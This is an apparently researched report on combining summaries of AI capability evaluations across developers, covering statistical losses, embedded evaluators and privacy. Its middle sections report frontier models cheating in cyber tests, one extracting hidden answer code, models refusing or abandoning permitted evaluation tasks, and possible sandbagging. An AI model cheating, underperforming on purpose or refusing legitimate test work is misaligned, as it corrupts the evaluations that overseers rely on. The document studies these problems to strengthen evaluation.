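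| Marker and outcome | Studies reporting it | Correlation set to 0 | Correlation set to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCN, disease-free survival | 34 | 1.58 (0.13) | 1.57 (0.10) |
| Chromosome 1, disease-free survival | 8 | 1.29 (0.26) | 1.01 (0.29) |
| MYCN, overall survival | 50 | 1.73 (0.13) | 1.70 (0.11) |
| Chromosome 1, overall survival | 10 | 1.17 (0.22) | 1.13 (0.16) |

Three of the four estimates barely changed. The fourth, which had the fewest studies, fell from 1.29 to 1.01, so the estimated risk for patients with the deletion fell from 3.6 to 2.7 times that of other patients. This drop depended on how Jackson and colleagues estimated the variation between studies. When they used a simpler method, the fourth estimate stayed between 1.27 and 1.30 whatever correlation they assumed.

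The correlation mattered more in the comparison of the two markers. In separate analyses, MYCN's estimated effect on overall survival was 0.43 higher than that of the chromosome deletion. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of this difference is about 0.27, which is too large to rule out chance. The difference was statistically significant in the joint analysis with a correlation of 0.95, but that value was a guess and the conclusion depends on it.

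With few studies, the choice of method can matter more than the missing correlation. Jackson and colleagues also analysed six studies of a mutated gene in throat cancer, only three of which reported disease-free survival. Raising the assumed correlation from 0.7 to 0.95 changed the estimated effect on disease-free survival by no more than 0.04. Switching the estimation method changed the estimate by at least 0.45 and determined whether it was statistically significant. One method estimated the between-study correlation at 1 and the other at −1, the most extreme values possible, because six studies are too few to estimate it.

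In another of their examples, 39 studies of blood sugar and heart disease supplied all the within-study correlations. Separate analyses that ignored these correlations gave almost the same six effect estimates as the standard joint analysis, with no difference greater than 0.03, although the joint analysis gave larger standard errors for four of them.

Ignoring correlations can make results either too cautious or overconfident. *Meta-analyzing correlation matrices in the presence of hierarchical effect size multiplicity* warns that ignoring the dependence between estimates from the same sample makes standard errors too small and produces too many false positives. Jackson and colleagues cite a similar result for trials that measure patients repeatedly. When analysts fitted a trend through the pooled results but ignored the correlations between time points, the standard errors were too small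 and the estimated treatment effects too large.

### When the relationship between two outcomes is the question

Missing correlations are a more serious problem when researchers want to know whether a quick measurement can stand in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. In HIV trials, for example, a change in the number of certain immune cells might predict whether a treatment prevents AIDS or death.

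De Santis and Guolo (2026), in *Dealing with partial missing correlations in multivariate and surrogate meta-analyses*, simulated collections of 20 or 30 studies in which about 30% or half of the within-study correlations were missing. They tried filling the gaps with the average of the known correlations and leaving out the incomplete studies. Neither approach noticeably biased the average effects, but both could bias the estimated relationship between the outcomes. In one case with 20 studies and half the correlations missing, the true effects were unrelated but the within-study correlations averaged 0.78. Filling the gaps with the average typically made the estimated between-study correlation about 0.12 too high, because some of the correlated error was counted as a relationship between the true effects.

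Another test used real data from 24 HIV studies, with about half of the known correlations deleted. Filling the gaps with the average changed the estimated relationship by only 1.5%. The original correlations all lay between −0.22 and 0.17, so a wrong guess could have little effect. Discarding the incomplete studies worked much worse in this example, changing the estimate by 22% and increasing its standard error by a third.

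### What carries over to AI evaluations

The argument from the gamma distribution carries over well to capability evaluations because it depends on the mathematics of a ratio, not on anything specific to disease. Strong correlations also occur in analyses of real data, with implied values of 0.88 for H7N9 and 0.93 for COVID-19.

The reassuring medical results carry over less well. Most of them concern an average effect across many studies, but the average capability of all developers' models is of little use to a developer choosing safeguards for its own model. Riley's first condition for a negligible effect may well hold for such an average, since models differ greatly in capability, but that doesn't show the effect is negligible for a threshold decision about one model.

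Averages are more useful for quantities that developers might share, such as the gain from better tools. For these quantities, missing correlations would probably do little harm if every developer ran the same tasks a similar number of times. They could do more harm if some developers measured only some of the quantities, as in the neuroblastoma studies. A pool of three to six developers would also be closer in size to the throat cancer example than to the 73 neuroblastoma studies, so its results could depend heavily on the choice of statistical method.

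De Santis and Guolo's results are most relevant to the relationship between test scores and harm. An automated test is a quick substitute for a human-uplift study, much as an immune cell count is a quick substitute for tracking AIDS or death. If a developer uses the same tasks or grader for both the test and the study, the errors in their results could be positively correlated. Pooling the results without those correlations could make the automated test look like a better predictor of uplift than it is. This is a greater concern than a slightly wrong average, because developers might rely on the test in place of uplift studies.

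A developer could measure part of the loss by splitting its own results into artificial sites, as Busch-Moreno and Kraemer did with the H7N9 patients. It could then run the same chain with and without correlations and compare both with a full-data analysis that uses the same priors. No transcripts would have to leave the company. But the artificial sites would share models, tasks and graders, so the experiment would not measure how differences between developers affect the result.

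## What else is lost when only summaries are exchanged?

Even if a developer sends its means and full covariance matrix, the receiver doesn't see the runs, so it has to accept the developer's statistical model and judgement of which runs succeeded. An error in either can shift the estimates by much more than the posterior's standard deviation, and the receiver couldn't detect it from the summary.

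### A model that the receiver can't check

Suppose a developer runs an AI model ten times on each of ten tasks and counts 50 successes. If it starts from a flat prior and treats the runs as independent, its posterior for the success rate is Beta(51, 51), with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The posterior is the same whether the model passed every task five times out of ten or always passed five tasks and always failed the other five. In the second case, the repeat runs add almost no information, and counting each task once gives a standard deviation of about 14 points. Nguyen and Fithian found that such all-or-nothing results are common in METR's data.

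Anyone with the raw results could find this problem with a posterior predictive check, which simulates new data from the fitted statistical model and compares them with the real data. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all ten runs of a task would have the same result about once in 500 times. Seeing this on all ten tasks would be overwhelming evidence against the statistical model. A receiver who has only the posterior can run the same simulation but has no real data to compare it with.

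The receiver can't fit a better model either. The success curve with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6 crosses 50% at 128 minutes. If a broken tool ruins 15% of runs at every task length, the 50% point drops to 85 minutes. An analyst with the individual results could fit a curve that levels off at 85% and recover the 128 minutes. The receiver can't do this with only the means and covariance matrix of *a* and *b*, because the sender has already fitted a curve that rises to 100%.

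A similar difficulty arises when the sender later improves its model. Lipei Du points out in *Sequential Bayesian inference with correlated heavy-ion datasets* that a revised model changes the likelihood of the old measurements, so the analyst has to replace the old likelihood. Multiplying the old posterior by the new likelihood would count the same data twice. If a developer regrades its 40 runs and sends a second summary, the receiver must remove the first summary before adding the second.

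The receiver can at least tell from a large disagreement that something may be wrong. If one developer reports a success rate of 50% for a public model and another reports 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap is 2.8 times its own standard deviation. But the two summaries don't show whether the cause is the statistical model, the grading or the choice of tasks.

### What the transcripts would have shown

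A pass rate doesn't distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that won't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows how often this matters. The institute ran nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 cybersecurity tasks, ten times each, producing 6,390 transcripts. In each task, an agent had to get into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text, called a flag.

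One model, labelled B4, didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It mostly refused by typing an apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it refused. B5, a newer model from the same developer, refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% of its transcripts contained a warning that the request had broken the developer's usage policy.

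On ten tasks that no model solved, three other models gave up in 20% to 60% of their messages, by declaring the task impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. The same three often failed to call a tool when their instructions required it, a problem that better instructions might have fixed. Two reasoning models from the other developer hardly used their reasoning mode, although the institute had set it to high.

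The institute also published a shorter account in October 2025, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. It gives a refusal rate of 10% for one agent and policy warnings in 30% of attempts for another. In the full study, both figures are for B5. The short version also omits that B4 refused three times as often as B5.

Refusals and broken tools make a model look less capable, while successful cheating makes it look more capable. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it in cyber tests. The institute counts any action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules and that serves as a shortcut to the goal. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't part of the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model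 the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures include failed attempts, and they are lower bounds because the automated monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some attempts. The institute reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability estimate, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its results. If a developer skipped this step, it could report the same kind of estimate, but the estimate would mean something very different. The receiver couldn't apply a standard correction, because the rate of cheating showed no clear trend with capability and seemed to depend on how each developer trained its model.

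Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 20 genuine successes, 40 genuine failures, 30 refusals and 10 passes that it got by cheating. Five scoring rules would each give the model a different score, depending on how they treat the refusals and the cheating.

| Scoring rule | Successes / runs counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals are failures, cheats are successes | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Refusals and cheats are failures | 20 / 100 | 20% |
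| Drop refusals, cheats are successes | 30 / 70 | 43% |
| Drop refusals, cheats are failures | 20 / 70 | 29% |
| Drop refusals and cheats | 20 / 60 | 33% |

With a flat prior, the 30 successes in 100 runs give a posterior standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, so the highest and lowest estimates are about five standard deviations apart. Dropping refusals makes sense if an attacker could get around them, for instance with a jailbreak. But if the model mostly refused tasks it would have failed anyway, dropping them overstates its capability.

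A summary can hide how much an estimate depends on the way cheating is scored. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Dropping those runs gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. If a developer shared only the first estimate and its interval, the receiver would see nothing unusual and could not calculate the other two.

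Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to detect from summaries alone. A model that recognises a test might fail on purpose, and its record of passes and failures would look like that of a weaker model. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, though this doesn't show that it failed on purpose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of being evaluated among the reasons that testing only the finished model is insufficient.

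Transcripts don't settle every case. The AI Security Institute found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and that when asked afterwards they described it as wrong less than half the time. In its refusal study, the institute couldn't determine how many of the failures better prompting would have prevented. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it infeasible to read every transcript by hand, so it used language models to help search for cheating. The reviewing models can also make mistakes, but someone with the transcripts can check their findings and regrade the runs.

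### When two developers' data are not independent

A developer's covariance matrix records only the correlations among that developer's own estimates. If two developers use the same tasks or the same grader, their datasets are also dependent on each other, but neither matrix shows this. A hub that adds up their precisions will then count some of the evidence twice.

Suppose five developers estimate the slope of the success curve with equal precision, and the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5 because the developers use the same tasks. Adding the precisions gives a pooled variance one-fifth of a single developer's, but the true variance is three-fifths, so the pooled 95% interval would contain the right slope only about 74% of the time. The five estimates combined are less precise than two independent estimates would be, and adding more developers with the same correlation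 would never make them more precise than two.

Ignoring dependence doesn't always make a pooled result overconfident. Du's study had four unknown parameters and simulated six measurements from collisions between heavy atomic nuclei: three of how many particles come out and three of how unevenly they spread. Du varied the correlation between the two groups' errors from 0 to 0.7. At each level, Du compared a joint analysis that used the true correlation with a chain that treated the groups as independent, using the posterior from the particle counts as the prior for the spread measurements.

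Any correlation above zero caused some error. The chain distorted the two parameters that mainly govern the spread of the particles much more than the two that govern their number. By Du's measure, the spread measurements contained more information about the first pair than the chain indicated, and less about the overall scale of the collision.

An error shared by two evaluations can be useful. Suppose a developer is unsure of its model's capability mainly because its evaluation tasks may be unusually easy. A second developer runs the same tasks on a model whose capability both developers already know. This result contains no direct information about the first model, but it shows whether the tasks were easy. If the errors in the two results have a correlation of 0.7, accounting for that correlation cuts the variance of the first developer's estimate by 49%. Treating the results as independent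 doesn't reduce the variance.

The correct update needs the first developer's measurements and the covariance between the two datasets. When that covariance is unknown, Du suggests trying several plausible values, which shows how much the answer depends on the covariance but not which answer is right. Reversing the order of the chain doesn't reveal the error, because the chain gives the same wrong answer in both directions.

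Two developers can study the same quantity and still have independent data. If they estimate a common slope from different tasks with different graders, their results will tend to agree because the slope is the same, but their errors will be independent, so adding the precisions is correct. To tell whether the errors are independent, the receiver needs to know which tasks and graders the sender used, and a posterior doesn't include this.

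Leaked tasks create another kind of dependence. Suppose 8 of one developer's 40 tasks end up in a rival's training data, and the rival's model then passes all 8. If its success rate on the other tasks is 30%, its overall score rises to 44%. An analysis that estimates task difficulty from both developers' results will also underestimate the difficulty of those 8 tasks, which lowers its estimate of every other model that passed them. Someone with the results for each task might notice the sudden improvement on those 8 and remove them.

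### Rare successes and long tails

A mean and standard deviation completely describe a bell curve, but the posterior for a rare success is not bell-shaped. Suppose a model fails in all of 20 independent attempts. With a flat prior, the posterior for its success rate is Beta(1, 21), which is highest at zero and has a long tail to the right. Its mean is 4.5% and its standard deviation is 4.3 percentage points. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts 15% of its probability on success rates below zero.

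The error on the dangerous side is more serious. The table compares the exact posterior with two bell curves, one fitted to the success rate and the other to its log-odds.

| Chance that the true rate is above | Exact | Bell curve on the rate | Bell curve on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 14% |
| 15% | 3.3% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 0.02% | 4.5% |

For a capability threshold of 20%, a bell curve fitted to the success rate understates the risk that the rate exceeds the threshold by a factor of about 50. A bell curve fitted to the log-odds is usually a better approximation, but when there are no successes it overstates the same risk by a factor of almost five. Both approximations are reasonable near 10%, so a check there wouldn't reveal these errors.

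Pooling makes the problem worse because the small standard deviation gives the failures too much weight. Suppose the model is publicly available and a second developer, using separate tasks from the same pool, gets 4 successes in 20 attempts. The exact pooled posterior is Beta(5, 37), with a mean of 11.9% and a 61% chance that the true rate is above 10%. A hub that received only a mean and standard deviation from each developer would combine them into a bell curve with a mean of 8.1% and estimate that chance at 32%.

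In this case the first developer could describe its posterior exactly by sending the numbers 1 and 21. The posterior for a success curve fitted with a hierarchical model has no such short description, and its tail can be very long. When METR dropped the cheating runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval extends 2.4 doublings below the estimate and 7.3 above it, so the posterior is badly skewed even on a logarithmic scale. An interval with the same width in doublings, but centered on the estimate, would run from about 2 to 2,100 hours and leave out most of the upper tail.

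The prior also matters more when successes are rare. After the same 20 failures, the Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives a mean of 2.4% instead of 4.5%. A receiver can correct for this only if it knows both the sender's prior and the exact shape of the posterior.

### The sender's choices

So far we have assumed that the sender is honest. A dishonest sender could invent its numbers, but it could also mislead a rival by reporting only some of its real results. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each run, and its developer tests it in five batches of 20. There is a 48% chance that at least one batch contains no successes. The developer could send the posterior from that batch and omit the other four. Reading the 20 transcripts wouldn't expose this, because they would all be real failures. To detect the omission, the receiver would have to know how many runs the developer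 made.

The sender can also choose the scoring rule. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol all came from the same runs, and a developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could argue for the lowest. A sender might also want to exaggerate how much a model improves with better tools, because the receiver might then adopt expensive safeguards that it didn't need.

A short statement can also hide how close a result is to a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just under two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section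 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but readers couldn't see the uncertainty around it. A posterior summary would have been more informative, provided the receiver had reason to believe it.

### Could an embedded evaluator vouch for a summary?

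An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but belongs to an outside organisation. They could read the transcripts that the company won't send to a rival, confirm that the summary includes every run, and refit the statistical model. A fairly small sample would reveal common problems. The lowest rate of attempted cheating in the AI Security Institute's tests was 7.8% of runs. At that rate, a random sample of 40 transcripts has a 96% chance of including at least one attempt. Estimating a rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points would take nearly 400 transcripts.

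More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They asked companies to:

- use evaluators that they don't own and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings;
- embed several organisations and let them disclose their disagreements;
- let evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions only for a limited time and for specified reasons;
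- protect evaluators from retaliation, including the loss of funding;
- give them the same access as highly privileged employees.

An evaluator certifying a summary most needs access to the underlying evidence and the freedom to publish what it finds. It can't rule out selective reporting if it sees only selected transcripts. It is also of little use to the summary's receiver if it can't publish its doubts.

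Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to exchanging only summaries. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a METR team, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it couldn't make all the relevant information public, so evaluators would see it and share evidence and conclusions instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can require redactions of some sensitive findings. It can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

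In the first large assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the missing material, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

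Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, and in a pool the receiver is one of those developers. A certificate would therefore probably give a conclusion with little evidence behind it. That may be enough for a summary of cyberattack tests, because the evaluator would have to confirm specific facts, such as the number of runs and the scoring rule, that reveal much less than data on how fast a company's research is progressing.

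OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but concluded that the agreements fell short of the promise.

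One of the four projects resembles certification. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception and reward hacking. A similar review of dangerous-capability evaluations would address most of the doubts about a summary. A team from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed to let the team publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A receiver would need the same information about a certifier's review to judge how much the certificate was worth.

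Some critics would give any such certificate little weight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies. These objections are strongest when an evaluator has to stop a company from doing something. Checking a table of numbers requires less power, but the evaluator must still be willing to publish unfavorable findings about its host.

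METR's terms have varied between evaluations. For the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR said OpenAI's review had not led it to change any conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its confidentiality agreements allow it to compare the two companies' tasks and graders, it might be able to tell whether their datasets depend on each other, which neither company can do from its own data. But if METR misjudged the same kind of run at both companies, its certificates would contain the same mistake, and a hub would count them as two independent results.

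## Can the loss be repaired without exchanging raw data?

Developers can undo most of the damage from dropped correlations, and the easiest way to do so discloses nothing extra. Catching errors from a wrong statistical model or a lenient grader takes far more effort, because the developers would have to analyse their raw results together inside a system that neither can look into.

### Choosing better parameters

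In the success-curve example, developer A's estimates of *a* and *b* had a correlation of 0.95, because *a* refers to a one-minute task and A's most informative tasks took about an hour. A could instead report *c*, the log-odds on a 64-minute task:

log-odds of success = c − b·(x − 6)

Since *c* = *a* − 6*b*, A's estimate of *c* is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The covariance of *c* and *b* is the covariance of *a* and *b* minus six times the variance of *b*, or 0.228 − 0.240 = −0.012, which gives a correlation of only −0.16.

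The 50% point is now at x = 6 + c/b. Because *c* is estimated at 0, a small error in *b* hardly moves this point, and the marginals give its variance correctly to a first approximation. The 80% point, at about 24 minutes, depends on both parameters. The marginals of *c* and *b* overstate its variance by 18%, whereas those of *a* and *b* overstated it twelvefold. At the 20% point, nearly three hours, the new marginals understate the variance by 13%.

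Gamma-ray astronomers have a similar problem. The brightness of many sources falls with energy along a straight line on logarithmic scales, so it also has a level and a slope. The *Fermi Large Area Telescope Second Source Catalog* (2011) gives each source's brightness at its own "pivot energy", where the relative uncertainty is smallest. For a straight line, the errors in level and slope are uncorrelated there. A's pivot is at 5.7 doublings, or 52 minutes. A would have to send the pivot as a fifth number, which B could use to work out the original correlation (5.7 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2 = 0.95). The marginals at the pivot, plus the pivot itself, therefore contain as much information as the covariance matrix.

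Agreeing on one reference difficulty avoids the fifth number, but it fails when developers' tasks centre on different difficulties. With a slope of 0.6 and a common reference of 64 minutes, the correlation between *c* and *b* would be about 0.80 for a model with a 50% point of 17 hours and about −0.55 for a model with a 50% point of 16 minutes. No single reference suits both, and any agreed reference would go out of date as models improve. It is better for each developer to report its own pivot, since a receiver can convert the estimates exactly to any other reference.

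In the grader example, the developer could likewise report the sum of true successes and wrongful passes (10%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points) and the difference between them (0, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points). These two estimates are uncorrelated, so four numbers describe the posterior completely. With ten parameters, uncorrelated combinations always exist, but the receiver generally needs 45 more numbers to convert them back into the original parameters, which is the same as the number of correlations the summary left out.

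### Widening the stated uncertainties

A receiver that can't influence what the sender reports can still protect itself from overconfidence. Koch's rule is to set the unknown correlations to zero and then multiply the variances by the number of blocks, where a block is a group of parameters with known covariances. A receiver with only marginals has one block per parameter, so with ten parameters it would multiply each variance by ten.

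The rule works because correlations can increase the variance only up to a limit. If each parameter is measured in units of its own standard deviation, the variances along the posterior's independent directions add up to the number of parameters, whatever the correlations are, so no direction can have a variance greater than that number.

Koch assumes that the new data provide little information about the parameters in the prior, and that the quantity of interest varies linearly with those parameters over their range of uncertainty. If the relationship is curved, widening the prior can also shift the central estimate. Koch can only bound that shift, because the marginals don't determine which estimate is right.

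The first assumption fails for developer B, whose own data link *a* and *b* closely. But the rule still works for normal posteriors, because A's widened covariance matrix is at least as large as the true one in every direction. When B combines either matrix with independent data, the widened one still gives a result at least as large as the true one does. The table compares the results B would get from different versions of A's summary.

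| What B uses from A | Numbers sent | Gain in the precision of B's 50% point | B's reported SD of *a* | Actual SD of the error in *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals of *a* and *b* | 4 | 5% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| The same, with variances doubled | 4 | 2.5% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Marginals of *c* and *b* | 4 | about 100% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Means and covariance matrix | 5 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Doubling the variances corrects B's overconfidence about *a*, but it also halves the little information B has about the 50% point. A's widened summary alone would give a 95% interval of about 2.5 minutes to 28 hours for the 50% point. Koch recommends the rule for parameters that contribute little to the final uncertainty, but warns that the rule may be unacceptable for parameters that dominate that uncertainty, as *a* and *b* do here.

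A sender could reduce how much the variances need to be inflated by stating an upper limit on the size of its correlations. If none exceeds 0.2 in absolute value, multiplying the variances by 1.2 is enough for two parameters, and by 2.8 for ten. This works well with better parameters, which make a low limit possible.

The factors also don't have to be equal. According to *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (2010), a receiver can divide each block's covariance by its own weight, as long as the weights add to one. Equal weights reproduce Koch's rule. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would multiply the first parameter's variance by 1.25 and the second's by 5, which makes sense if the second parameter hardly matters.

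Engineers use the same idea when two estimates may share errors, for instance because two robots rely on the same map. Their method, covariance intersection, takes a weighted average of the two precision matrices instead of adding them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends choosing the weights that minimize the combined uncertainty. The result is never overconfident, whatever the true correlation, but it can be very cautious. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. The combined variance would be 0.5 if they were independent, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

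The five developers' slope estimates had errors with a correlation of 0.5 because they shared tasks. Covariance intersection would give a pooled variance equal to a single developer's, although the true pooled variance was three-fifths of that. If the developers could measure the correlation between their errors, they could safely claim this reduction.

### Estimating the missing correlations

A receiver with enough summaries may be able to estimate a correlation that nobody reported. Shang, Tsao and Zhang (2025), in *Estimation of Bivariate Normal Distributions from Marginal Summaries in Clinical Trials*, consider many studies that each measure the same two quantities, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Each study publishes the two means, the two variances and the number of participants. A receiver can't estimate the correlation from one study's summaries. But if the studies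 with unusually high systolic averages also tend to have unusually high diastolic averages, the two pressures must be correlated in the population that all the participants came from.

The method turns this into a likelihood. For any proposed population correlation, normal theory gives the probability of a study's means, variances and sample correlation. Since the study didn't publish its sample correlation, the method averages over every value from −1 to 1. It then multiplies the results for all the studies and finds the population correlation that makes the published numbers most probable. The population means and variances have simple estimates of their own, so the correlation is the only unknown in the search.

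Shang and colleagues tested the method on simulated studies, repeating each setting 1,000 times. The table shows the results for studies with 100 to 200 participants.

| Studies | Average error, true correlation 0.5 | Width of 95% interval | Average error, true correlation 0.9 | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

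Larger studies hardly helped, because the information comes from differences between studies. With 10 studies, the intervals contained the true value about 92% of the time, slightly less often than they should have. Even the good results for a correlation of 0.9 leave the variance of a difference quite uncertain. That variance is proportional to 1 − r, so for an interval from 0.82 to 0.96, it is more than four times as large at 0.82 as at 0.96.

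Shang and colleagues also tested the method on real data, treating 22 assessment centres of the UK Biobank, a large health study, as separate studies. The true correlation between the two blood pressures was 0.67 for Irish participants and 0.75 for Chinese participants. The method's estimates were closer to these values than estimates based only on the centres' averages.

The recommended minimum for this method is 20 studies, while a pool of AI developers might have three to six members. The method also assumes that every study samples the same population, but developers test different models. A stronger model will probably do better at both web hacking and reverse engineering, and the method would wrongly treat this difference between models as a correlation within each developer's results. Developers could meet the conditions by testing one public model on 20 or more batches of similar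 tasks, but a developer able to send 20 summaries could more easily send the correlation itself.

The method recovers the correlation between two measured variables, but a posterior summary requires the correlation between two parameters. The two correlations are the same if the parameters are the averages of the two variables and every participant supplied both measurements. If each average comes from 100 participants but only 50 participants are in both groups, the correlation between the averages is half the correlation between the variables. The two correlations have no such simple relationship for a success curve, because the correlation between *a* and *b* depends mainly on how difficult the tasks were.

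Because of that dependence, a receiver that knows roughly which difficulties the sender tested has a better option, which is to calculate the correlation from the estimates themselves. The approximate formula for evenly spread tasks gave a correlation of 0.96 for A's curve. With that value, B would put the standard deviation of A's 50% point at 0.34 doublings, close to the correct 0.38. With a published list of tasks and the number of runs on each, B could calculate the correlation more exactly, provided the runs were independent.

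### Sending the covariance matrix

The covariance matrix of p parameters has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries. The short summary includes the p variances, so a developer with two parameters has to send only one more number. Hospitals that use Bayesian Federated Inference already send the precision matrix, which contains the same information as the covariance matrix.

The sender shouldn't round a high correlation too much. Rounding A's correlation from 0.95 down to 0.9 doubles the calculated variance of the 50% point, and rounding it up to 1 makes the matrix impossible to invert.

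A rival can learn a good deal from the marginals alone. In the earlier beta example, A's success rate had a mean of 31% and a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. A rival who knows that A started from a flat prior can calculate from these figures that A made about 41 runs, and the true number was 40. The means also show how strong the model is, which is probably the most commercially sensitive fact in the summary.

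The covariance matrix of a success curve reveals some additional information about the tests. In a curve fitted to independent runs, each run adds p(1 − p) to the precision of the log-odds, where p is the chance of success, and this is never more than a quarter. The log-odds at A's pivot have a precision of 7.1, so A must have made at least 29 runs. The pivot implies that the most informative tasks centred on 52 minutes, and the precision of the slope implies that their standard deviation was about 1.9 doublings. If the tasks were evenly spread, A made about seven runs per doubling.

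Sharing the correlation doesn't reveal what the tasks were or how the model solved them. A rival could also have guessed most of what it does reveal from the marginals, by assuming that the tasks were evenly spread. Sharing the correlation therefore discloses little compared with how much it improves the pooled estimate.

A larger matrix can disclose more. If a developer gives each of 40 tasks its own difficulty parameter and adds two parameters for the model, the matrix has 903 different entries. They would show how many tasks there are, which are hardest and which the developer ran most often. But the developer needs to send only the part that covers shared parameters. For a normal posterior, it can delete all other rows and columns from the covariance matrix without changing the joint distribution of the shared parameters. The same deletion doesn't work on the precision matrix. If only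 the slope and the grader's error rate are shared, the developer doesn't have to reveal its model's capability.

Medical researchers have found a more serious risk in systems that answer repeated queries about private data. *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* (Huth, Arruda and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can reconstruct every record using only means and covariances. The attacker sends the data owner a list of known random numbers, one for each patient, and asks for its covariance with a private variable. Each answer gives one linear equation in the patients' values. With as many lists as patients, the attacker can solve for every value. In a test on 250 synthetic body-mass measurements, the largest error was about two trillionths.

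Adding random noise to the answers didn't stop the attack, because the attacker could repeat the attack and average out the noise. A developer that sends one matrix of its own choosing is much safer, since the matrix's three numbers can't determine 40 separate results. But it shouldn't let the receiver choose what to calculate, and its updates can also reveal individual results. If its posterior is Beta(13, 29) on Monday and Beta(14, 29) on Tuesday, anyone who sees both can tell that it made one more run and the model succeeded. Sending updates only after large batches of runs would hide the individual results.

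### Sending draws or exchanging likelihoods

Posterior draws preserve the correlations and can also show that a posterior is skewed or has two peaks, which a covariance matrix can't. This extra detail also discloses more. For instance, two separate peaks might reveal to a rival that the developer is unsure how strong its own model is. As with the covariance matrix, the developer should remove all private parameters before sending the draws.

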